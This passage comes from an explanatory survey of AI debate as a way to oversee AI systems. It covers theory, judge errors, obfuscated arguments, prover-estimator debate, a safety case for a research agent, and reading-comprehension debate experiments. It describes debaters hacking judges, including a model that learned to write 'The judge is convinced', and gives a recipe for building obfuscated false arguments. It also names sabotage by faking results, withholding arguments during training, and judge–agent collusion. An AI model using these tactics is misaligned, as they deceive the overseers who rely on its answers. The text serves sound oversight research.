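Irving and colleagues had found a similar gap in their own scheme. Suppose the question is how an epidemic will probably develop, and a debater presents a day-by-day forecast in which chance makes things slightly worse every day. The opponent can challenge any day, but each day is plausible by itself and only the whole sequence is extremely improbable, like 100 heads in a row. Splitting the forecast into shorter periods therefore never reveals a false step. The opponent might find an overall measure showing that the luck was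 too one-sided, but Irving and colleagues didn't think such a measure would always exist. The opponent might instead present a second plausible forecast with a different outcome, but a dishonest debater could do the same to a fair forecast. They left the problem open.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, the players also competed by choosing what to reveal, because the liar could show only real pixels. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. With four pixels, the same change lowered the honest player's win rate from 85.2% to 59.7%. A liar that has committed to a particular claim has fewer ways to mislead, at least when the judge is an image classifier.

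### When opposing interests bring out the facts

Economists studied selective evidence long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered a decision-maker who depends on verifiable information from people with a stake in the decision, and asked whether competition between those people would bring all of it out.

Milgrom and Roberts found that whether competition between interested parties helps depends on the listener. Suppose someone buying a used car knows which facts matter and what the seller wants. If the seller praises the engine and the brakes but doesn't mention the gearbox, the buyer assumes the gearbox is bad, so a seller with a good gearbox has a strong reason to mention it. A listener this sophisticated may not need competition. A less sophisticated or less well-informed listener won't draw such conclusions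 from silence, and competition generally isn't enough to make up for that. But they also found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the listener's need for sophistication.

This last result is the encouraging one for debate. A judge who has seen only the 20 and the 30 doesn't need to be suspicious if an opponent gains by revealing the smaller numbers. But opposition between the debaters may not be enough. In the earlier bridge example, neither debater had any reason to mention the faulty soil survey. Debates are also limited in length, so some relevant facts may not fit.

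Kovařík and Carey examined the effect of this limit by modelling a judge who updates correctly on each fact but doesn't ask why a debater chose to reveal it. They assumed that letting the judge verify one fact per debate would deter lying. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the judge can sometimes reach the right answer without hearing them all.

In an invented example, the debate is about whether a painting is genuine, and the judge starts at even odds. Three facts support the painting, and multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2. Three facts count against it, and divide the odds by 4, 2 and 2. All six together give odds of 64/16, or 4 to 1, so the correct answer in this model is 80%. If each debater has two turns and uses its strongest facts, the judge ends at

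(8 × 4) / (4 × 2) = 4 to 1

This is exactly right because the two unmentioned facts would have cancelled each other out. In general, the judge's error depends on how much more evidence one side left unsaid than the other.

Suppose the case for the painting has ten minor facts, each of which doubles the odds, and the case against it has two major facts, each of which divides the odds by 8.

- With all twelve facts, the odds are 2¹⁰/8² = 16 to 1, or 94%.
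- With two turns each, they are 2²/8² = 1 to 16, or 6%.

The debater for the painting would need seven turns to raise the judge's confidence above 50%. The side with more evidence loses a short debate because its evidence comes in smaller pieces.

A dishonest debater can also waste its opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey described questions with unlikely problems that have equally unlikely solutions. For example, a machine part may have failed one inspection because of a faulty gauge and later passed a proper retest. If the dishonest debater reveals the failure, the judge becomes almost certain that the machine is unsafe, and the honest debater has to use a turn to report the retest. If each misleading fact takes three others to explain away, the honest debater needs twelve turns to answer what the dishonest one revealed in four.

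Kovařík and Carey warned that behaviour seen only in their worst cases might become normal with a biased judge. They suggested modelling bias as wrong starting odds. In the first version of the painting example, a judge who started at 16 to 1 against the painting would end at 20% instead of 80% after hearing the same four facts.

### How many errors a short debate must leave

Since a listener can't hear everything, another approach is to look for the rules that waste the least information. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) does this for a very small problem with two options and five equally important aspects, each favouring one option. The right option is the one that most aspects favour. The two debaters know all five aspects, and the listener knows none.

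In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, each argument truthfully reveals one aspect that favours the speaker, and the listener can hear only two arguments in total. A rule fixed in advance determines which arguments win, and the listener applies it without error. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how few of the 32 possible combinations of aspects could produce the wrong result.

| Format | Fewest wrong results out of 32 |
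|---|---|
| One debater reveals two aspects | 4 |
| Both debaters reveal one aspect at the same time | 5 |
| One debater reveals an aspect, then the other replies | 3 |

When the second debater can reply, errors can fall to 3 in 32, or about 9%, but the rule required is odd. For example, if the first debater cites aspect 1, the second can win only by citing aspect 2, and if the first cites aspect 3, the second can win only by citing aspect 4. Although all five aspects matter equally, the listener has to single one out and treat the failure to cite it as an admission that it favours the other side.

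People may already reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in only one of four other cities. Half chose Manila, the closest, although distance is irrelevant to the question. But a rule simple enough to state in geographical terms is much less accurate. If the listener requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region, the listener reaches the wrong conclusion in 7 of 32 cases.

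A single debater does better with the same grouping, with only 4 wrong results if the listener requires the debater to cite two cities from the same group. Adding an opponent reduces errors in this model if the listener can use the complicated rule, but increases them if the listener can use only the simple one.

The errors disappear if debaters may make broad claims as well as reveal facts. Suppose one debater names three aspects and says all three favour it, and the other wins only by showing that one doesn't. The first debater can make an irrefutable claim exactly when most aspects favour it, so the result is right in all 32 cases, although the listener sees at most one piece of evidence. In the prime-number debate, one debater similarly makes a large claim and the opponent looks for the part that is false.

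Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, similarly concluded that even very limited proof can be enough to get interested parties to reveal what they know. As Glazer and Rubinstein describe the work, the listener can believe one party's claim unless the other refutes it. Kovařík and Carey also thought that broad claims were likely to be critical to the success of debate, and listed the lack of them as a limitation of their own model. Under this rule, if broad claims were allowed, the painting's defender could claim all ten minor facts in a single turn, and an opponent who couldn't refute any of them would have to let the claim stand. But the listener would also accept ten invented facts if the opponent didn't know they were false.

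## How a false answer could win against a strong opponent

A stronger opponent would recognise the invented facts, but a false answer could still win if the judge makes a mistake that no reply corrects, or if the argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Both can happen even when each debater uses its best available strategy.

### Random and systematic error

A judge who sometimes misreads a sentence makes random errors. Another judge would probably get the same question right, so a vote helps. Suppose three judges each err on a random 1% of questions, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same question, and the chance of that is

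3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The belief that 91 is prime is a systematic error. If all three judges hold it, they will vote for the wrong answer, and adding judges who share it won't change the result.

A debater can also look for errors of this kind, because it often has many ways to break a large question into small ones. Suppose the judge is predictably wrong on 1% of small questions, and the debater can steer the debate to any of 500 of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of being one the judge gets wrong, the chance that at least one is a weak spot is

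1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

This assumes that the debater can recognise the weak spot, and that the judge's mistake there helps the debater's side. It also leaves out the opponent's reply. A judge who thinks 91 is prime will probably change their mind when the opponent points out that 7 × 13 = 91, so the dangerous errors are those that remain after the best reply.

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. This has already happened in training with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model that learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

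### When debaters choose the questions

A biased judge is a problem even in an ideal debate, one that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has the judge rule on each. Real debates are meant to reach the same answer with far less work. As Irving pointed out, if people are systematically biased, the exhaustive debate may already give unsafe answers, and a protocol that copies it faithfully will give them too.

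In 2025 Irving looked for a protocol that could tolerate some of these errors. He assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In symbols,

P(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

The distribution μ gives how often each question comes up, and ε means little without it. In an invented example, the judge gets 100 of 10,000 ordinary engineering questions wrong, so ε is 1% on those questions. If trained debaters end nearly every dispute on one of the 100, the judge will be wrong in nearly every debate, although the 1% figure is still accurate for ordinary questions.

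Developers can always see which questions their trained debaters bring to the judge by running the debaters, but they may not know the ordinary distribution. Irving stressed that the error rate remains an assumption in both cases.

His proposed rule applies to a debate in which one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it:

1. Bob picks a set of questions on which he doesn't trust the judge. The set may cover at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ.
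2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in Bob's set, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own.

If Alice's claim is false and she is relying on the judge's mistakes, an honest Bob can include those mistakes in the set of answers he overwrites and correct them. But when Alice's claim is true, a dishonest Bob can use his set to reverse answers the judge got right. Alice therefore needs an argument that holds up whichever set of answers Bob changes. If her only evidence that a bridge is safe is one load test, Bob can overwrite the judge's answer about that test. If she also has a stress calculation and the record of an identical bridge, he may not be able to overwrite enough answers to defeat her argument.

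Irving concluded that, when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. This protects against false claims, but it also means that some true claims lose. For debaters with limited computing power, he expected a weaker result at best, since Bob could only use sets with a reasonably short description.

Bob's set may also be far too large to write down. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it each time so that it can't adapt to the debate. The developers could test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this.

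A commenter asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to check the judge's against. One suggestion in reply was to use larger teams, more expertise and more time to get better answers to some questions, which would give a partial check. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little, though the person who suggested this called it "not amazing". This would set ε near the highest value at which the system still makes progress, which may be lower than the judge's errors require.

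The same commenter raised a problem that would remain even with a perfect judge. Suppose the judge can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. Bob could put every one of them in his set and overwrite the answers, so Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge. Many practical questions seem to have this form. Everything relevant to one bridge is a tiny part of engineering, so a rule that measures Bob's set against all of engineering might let him overwrite all the evidence.

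### Juries with different weaknesses

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

The earlier numbers show why diversity among jurors would matter. Suppose each juror is predictably wrong on 1% of questions, the jury decides by majority vote, and the debater can again choose from 500 questions.

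| Jury | Chance that at least one of the 500 questions fools the majority |
|---|---|
| One judge | 99.3% |
| Three judges with the same weak spots | 99.3% |
| Three judges with independent weak spots | 14% |
| Five judges with independent weak spots | 0.5% |
| Three judges who share a tenth of their weak spots and are otherwise independent | 46% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. If every juror is wrong on the same 0.1% of questions, the debater's chance can't fall below 39%, however many jurors there are. People from different backgrounds may have different blind spots, but they also share some, such as difficulty with very small probabilities. Copies of one AI model may share nearly all of theirs. Voudouris and colleagues also warn about shared biases, which a larger jury would not remove.

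They leave open several questions about jury design, including whether to weight votes by confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case first, and whether to mix people with AI models. They also argue that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer it to, not just on average. Confidence-weighted voting improved the accuracy of human judges in the one set of experiments on their proposal, which a later section describes.

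### Flaws that neither debater can find

A judge who answers every question correctly can still reach the wrong verdict. *Debate update* (2020) reports that Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules allowed cross-examination of a copy of the debater saved earlier, which wouldn't know what had been said since.

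They found no such remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

Suppose the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two large primes. The liar says it is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The opponent knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The opponent asks for the range to be split in half, as in the debate about the primes below 64. But to pick the right half this time, the opponent has to know where the factor is, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

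Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of this kind. Narrowing the range to a single candidate takes about 1,000 halvings, so an opponent who guesses each time will almost certainly end up with a number that isn't a factor. The judge correctly finds that this number doesn't divide RSA-2048 and rules for the liar.

The researchers didn't think the factoring example would defeat debate, because the opponent could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so its failure to name one is no evidence that none exists. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, they thought a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that the judge couldn't tell from an honest one. They saw no way to find the flaw except by checking every step.

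A debater doesn't need to understand the flaw to build such an argument. Barnes and Christiano described a general method:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Repeat the process to support the new claim.

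After enough repetitions, the debater either reaches a claim that happens to be true or has collected enough false assumptions to easily derive a false conclusion.

### Why checking a few steps is not enough

Honest arguments can also be long, and a single mistake can ruin them. Imagine two arguments of 1,000 steps each, one sound and one with a single flaw. A judge who checks 100 steps at random is certain to find no error in the sound argument, but also has a 90% chance of finding none in the flawed one. By Bayes' rule, finding no error multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. For a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

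An honest opponent can say there is a flaw somewhere in the argument and admit it doesn't know where, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who always sides with the critic will reject long honest arguments, while one who always sides with the person making the argument will accept obfuscated ones.

The judge can do much better if the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If an argument fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding an error in a failed argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough for random checks to find a single flaw. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

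The honest arguments in the physics experiments were long and not very robust. Two published arguments already had 20 to 30 claims with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, its conclusion is 74% likely when each step is 99% likely, but only 29% likely when each is 96% likely. A judge would need unusually good calibration to tell a 99% likely step from a 96% likely one.

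An expert may have good reasons to reject an obfuscated argument but be unable to explain them to the judge. Barnes and Christiano thought experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts and instincts built up over many earlier cases. An AI system might similarly learn to recognise a wrong answer without learning a short proof that it is wrong.

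This makes the complexity results in the previous section less promising, since they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano thought people could trust only conclusions in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the checker may also make random choices. These are roughly the answers that a debater could support by writing out a complete, checkable argument, so debate would add much less than the original result suggested.

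The evidence that obfuscation works comes from a small group of people who were looking for weaknesses in debate. They showed that people can build obfuscated arguments on some questions, but not how often trained AI debaters would do so. They also found that obfuscation was less clearly useful to a liar in free-form debates, where evasion and deliberate misreading were already effective.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

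One way to prevent obfuscation is to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. An earlier protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras did this, but it gives up the main advantage of debate, that nobody has to produce the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) tries to keep that advantage with a protocol in which the opponent only has to give sensible probabilities instead of finding the flaw.

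The two debaters are a prover and an estimator. Leaving out some details, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
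5. That subclaim becomes the next one to break down, until the debate reaches a claim simple enough for the human judge.

At the last step, the prover's gain is

a × (h − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and h is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The prover sets a to +1 if it says p is too low, −1 if it says p is too high, and 0 if it thinks p is about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

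Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks one, says the figure is too low and sends it to the judge, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover does no better by saying the figure is too high. It also gets a small reward at the start for giving an answer that agrees with the estimator's first probability. If the estimator rates the conclusion as probably false, and the prover can't win anything back later by exposing bad estimates, the prover does better by giving the correct answer.

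If the prover is right and the estimator is dishonest, the prover can challenge the estimator's probabilities. An estimator that gives a true claim a 40% chance loses 0.60 when the judge accepts the claim. The protocol also penalises the estimator if its probability for a claim is inconsistent with its probabilities for the subclaims. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover that catches the estimator late still ends with a net gain.

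Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that can hold it to a low score without needing much more computing power than the prover. They also proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable.

### What stability rules out

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims change the conclusion's probability only slightly. Formally, changing every subclaim's probability by less than a small tolerance δ must change the conclusion's probability by less than ρδ. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so if every subclaim's probability changes by just under one percentage point, the conclusion's probability must change by less than half a point.

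Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, all true, and an estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. How much harm these small errors do depends on how the conclusion follows from the subclaims.

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Probability implied by the estimator, treating the subclaims as independent |
|---|---|
| All 100 must be true | 37% |
| Most of the 100 must be true | Almost exactly 100% |

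If a conclusion requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true, a dishonest estimator can claim that the conclusion is probably false while misstating the probability of each subclaim by only one percentage point. The honest prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of these estimates. If the conclusion requires only most of the subclaims to be true, the estimator has to be badly wrong about many of them to cast doubt on it, and the prover can then penalize it for those errors.

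The protocol therefore deals with Barnes and Christiano's dilemma by letting the critic win when an argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, because false arguments still lose. But the protocol may not be able to support true conclusions that depend on long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

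Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed how to make fragile arguments stable if each human judgement they need has enough independent evidence behind it. For example, the prover would ask the judge about many inspections of a bridge, rather than one, and go by the majority. This brings back a safety risk, because the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If all the inspectors used the same faulty gauge, or the judge misreads every report in the same way, the majority will be wrong, just as a vote among similar judges is wrong when they share a systematic error.

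The guarantees are also averages over many questions. If the prover's arguments are stable and it can answer all the subclaims, training that reaches the intended equilibrium gives correct answers with a probability above 1 − 4δ, or 96% if δ is 1%. The judge can't tell from this which debates end in a wrong answer. The proof that a good estimator exists constructs it using the correct answers, so nobody can build one this way. Developers would have to hope that training finds one.

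### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training models with this protocol. They used small Llama language models from Meta, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, as both prover and estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger AI models judged instead of a human.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned reliably. In the main run, which used the smallest model, the estimator was right about 60% of the time and showed no clear improvement. Its probabilities still varied widely in quality, even though training directly penalised the squared difference between each probability and the correct result. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The two larger models did not improve steadily either, and the largest took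 four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. Judging a subclaim can't settle a larger claim if the two are unrelated, so the rewards were probably mostly noise.

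Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and say scale isn't the only cause. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. All the models were far weaker than current ones, and Guan and Hou list model size and computing power among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, not to minimise the prover's reward as the protocol specifies.

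Guan and Hou don't consider the result a refutation of prover-estimator debate. The debates were shallow and the experiment had no test with hidden flaws, so it gives almost no evidence about whether the protocol stops obfuscation. It does show that a proof about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find them.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. They focus on the danger that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

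They planned to train the agent with prover-estimator debate, and their argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters using those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Guan and Hou's result bears on the first part, but Buhl and colleagues were more worried that a debater might deliberately avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. They didn't yet know how to rule this out.

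The second part depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues compare the trained debaters with the exhaustive debate in which the judge rules on every argument, and they need that debate to give true answers. They expect random errors to wash out during training, so they only ask for limits on systematic error. An AI model would stand in for the human judges, which creates two requirements:

- The people's judgements must have limited systematic error compared with reality.
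- The model's judgements must have limited systematic error compared with the people's.

Trial debates could provide some evidence for the first requirement. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to subjects where the answers aren't known. There, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the systematic error would have to be. The second requirement could fail if the judge model deliberately misrepresented people's views, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

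A false answer could win even if the judge rules correctly on every small question. A debater could use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense in another, so that each is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. A judge who sees only the final disputed claim can't notice the change. Questioning a saved copy of the debater can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step. Buhl and colleagues hoped a later protocol would combine the two.

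Before using a finished paper, the company would run several debates about it and accept it only if it passed them all. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of missing a fault in each debate, a faulty paper would pass three debates one time in a million. But if the judge systematically missed that kind of fault, the paper could pass every time.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each remaining error does as much damage as it can, and require that serious sabotage take more errors than the agent is likely to make. In an invented example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten errors, so the company would have to show that sabotage needs well over ten. The worst-case assumption allows for an agent that saves its errors for the moments when they matter most. But the error rate still depends on how often the judges are systematically wrong.

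Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and they didn't consider the whole argument strong with current techniques. They suggested better tools for judges, better selection of judges, and rules that let debaters block kinds of claims that people are likely to misjudge. They also limited the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, where they expected less moral and emotional bias. Irving, a co-author, thought optimism could bias judges there too. Many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise automated safety research, and people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

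## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

The safety case assumes that human judges usually reward correct answers. Experiments can test part of this assumption, and the best-known ones use short stories. The debaters have read the story, while the judge hasn't or has only looked at it briefly. This information gap stands in for the gap in ability between a future AI system and its overseer.

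The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts are old science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so general knowledge rarely helps. Experimenters kept two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. From 2023 they also used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

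Debaters can quote the story, and the judge can trust that the quoted words appear in it, but the debaters choose which words to quote.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, so they could look at any part of the story but did not have time to read it all.

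On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and careful ones. Judges' accuracy on those questions was:

- 68.0% with the story alone
- 73.3% with the story and the quotations
- 71.7% with the story, the quotations and the arguments

The order was much the same on the other questions. Quotations helped, and the arguments added nothing. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although the arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

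Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so neither side pointed out the other's mistakes. Nearly a quarter of the 91 judges who answered a survey also said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. The time limit probably mattered less, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

Later that year, the group added a second round of argument in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers attacked the existing arguments, and judges had five minutes to answer. In one example, the question is what an alien ship mainly wants, and the wrong answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quotes the ship's remark that its "masters" will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged, and argues that these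 masters are probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

Adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first round of arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Their wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%, and they abstained on the rest. These differences were too small to rule out chance, and only 16 judges took part. Under a different payment scheme, which made abstaining the better choice unless judges were at least 75% sure, the error rate was about 13% with or without arguments.

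This time the researchers pointed to the questions as an explanation. Some questions had one plainly false answer, which put its defenders at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and people could reasonably argue for either answer. Debate can't do much to reveal the correct answer if the answer key itself reflects a close judgment between the two.

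Both experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who can also search the evidence. An overseer of a much more capable system may be unable to search it, and would then have to rely on what the debaters choose to reveal.

### Taking the story away

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested that situation. Bowman, a co-author, had described the same experiment earlier. Nineteen people acted as both debaters and judges, including twelve members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Nobody judged a question about a story they had read. A debate ran as follows:

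1. The judge reads the question and gives a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge can ask questions, gives new probabilities and decides whether to continue.
4. If the debate continues, the debaters reply in turn, and each can write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities are the final verdict.

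The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. As with the predictor's loss in market making, the first term rewards honest probabilities. The second discourages judges from asking for more and more of the story. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice the space.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
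|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy (p = 0.04). If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. One more wrong verdict among the debates would have raised p to about 0.06. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, when the mix of judges had changed. After adjusting for who was judging, the difference was still significant, but only just.

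People arguing for a wrong answer without an opponent deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less effective at this. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for a correct one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize, while its honest ones left some doubt. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

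When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure of a verdict, they were overconfident, as they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident. The scoring rule penalised confident errors heavily. A judge who stopped at once and reported 50% would score −1, while a judge who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3. The average was −0.89 in human debate and −1.24 in human consultancy. Judges in human consultancy chose the right answer three times out of four but still scored worse on average than if they had reported 50% at once, partly because of the penalty for length.

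Some judges were much more accurate than others. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. With so few debates per judge, luck may explain some of the difference.

The researchers then read the human debates and consultancies that had ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each. A single failure could have several causes.

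- In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side.
- In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the last argument.
- In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

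Michael and colleagues took the first figure as grounds for optimism, since a more skilled honest debater would miss less. They noted that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the errors alone can't show which side would gain more.

Michael and colleagues offered several reasons why debate helped in their experiment but not in the earlier ones. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, and their judges could ask questions but could not skim the story. The experiments also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who had only the text and quotations, while Michael and colleagues compared judges who had two advisers with judges who had one.

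### Making AI debaters more persuasive

GPT-4's weak performance left open whether debate between AI systems could help. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used newer models and improved their arguments before the judge saw them. Each debate had three rounds. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, to keep the total amount of text equal.

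In the final test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers had chosen the judges from 30 candidates by how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with the others, without using the answer key for the hard questions.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
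| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | not tested | 92.5% |

Among judges who could not read the story, both people and models did best with debate. The human figure of 60% comes from a different set of questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. The comparison between debate and consultancy used the same 47 questions for both, and debate's advantage was significant whether or not judges could question the speakers.

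Debate accuracy was identical with and without questions from the judge, so questioning is less likely to explain why Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not. Extra rounds didn't help the model judges either. Hiding the story from the judge therefore looks like the more important difference, though the debaters and the comparison conditions had also changed.

Human judges were better calibrated with debates than with consultants. Discarding debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining several judges' confidence ratings raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a separately generated debate, so the gain may have come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. Combining ratings also doesn't test for weaknesses that all the judges share.

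Khan and colleagues used two methods to make debaters more persuasive. In best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of an argument, and another model picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. This second model can't see the story and isn't told which answer is correct. In critique-and-refinement, a model suggests improvements and the debater revises its argument. Best-of-N worked better, although its gains levelled off at about 16 versions for the strongest model.

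The researchers entered 20 debaters in a tournament. In each match, both debaters argued both sides of every question, so neither gained from having the easier answers. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was the judge. From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins:

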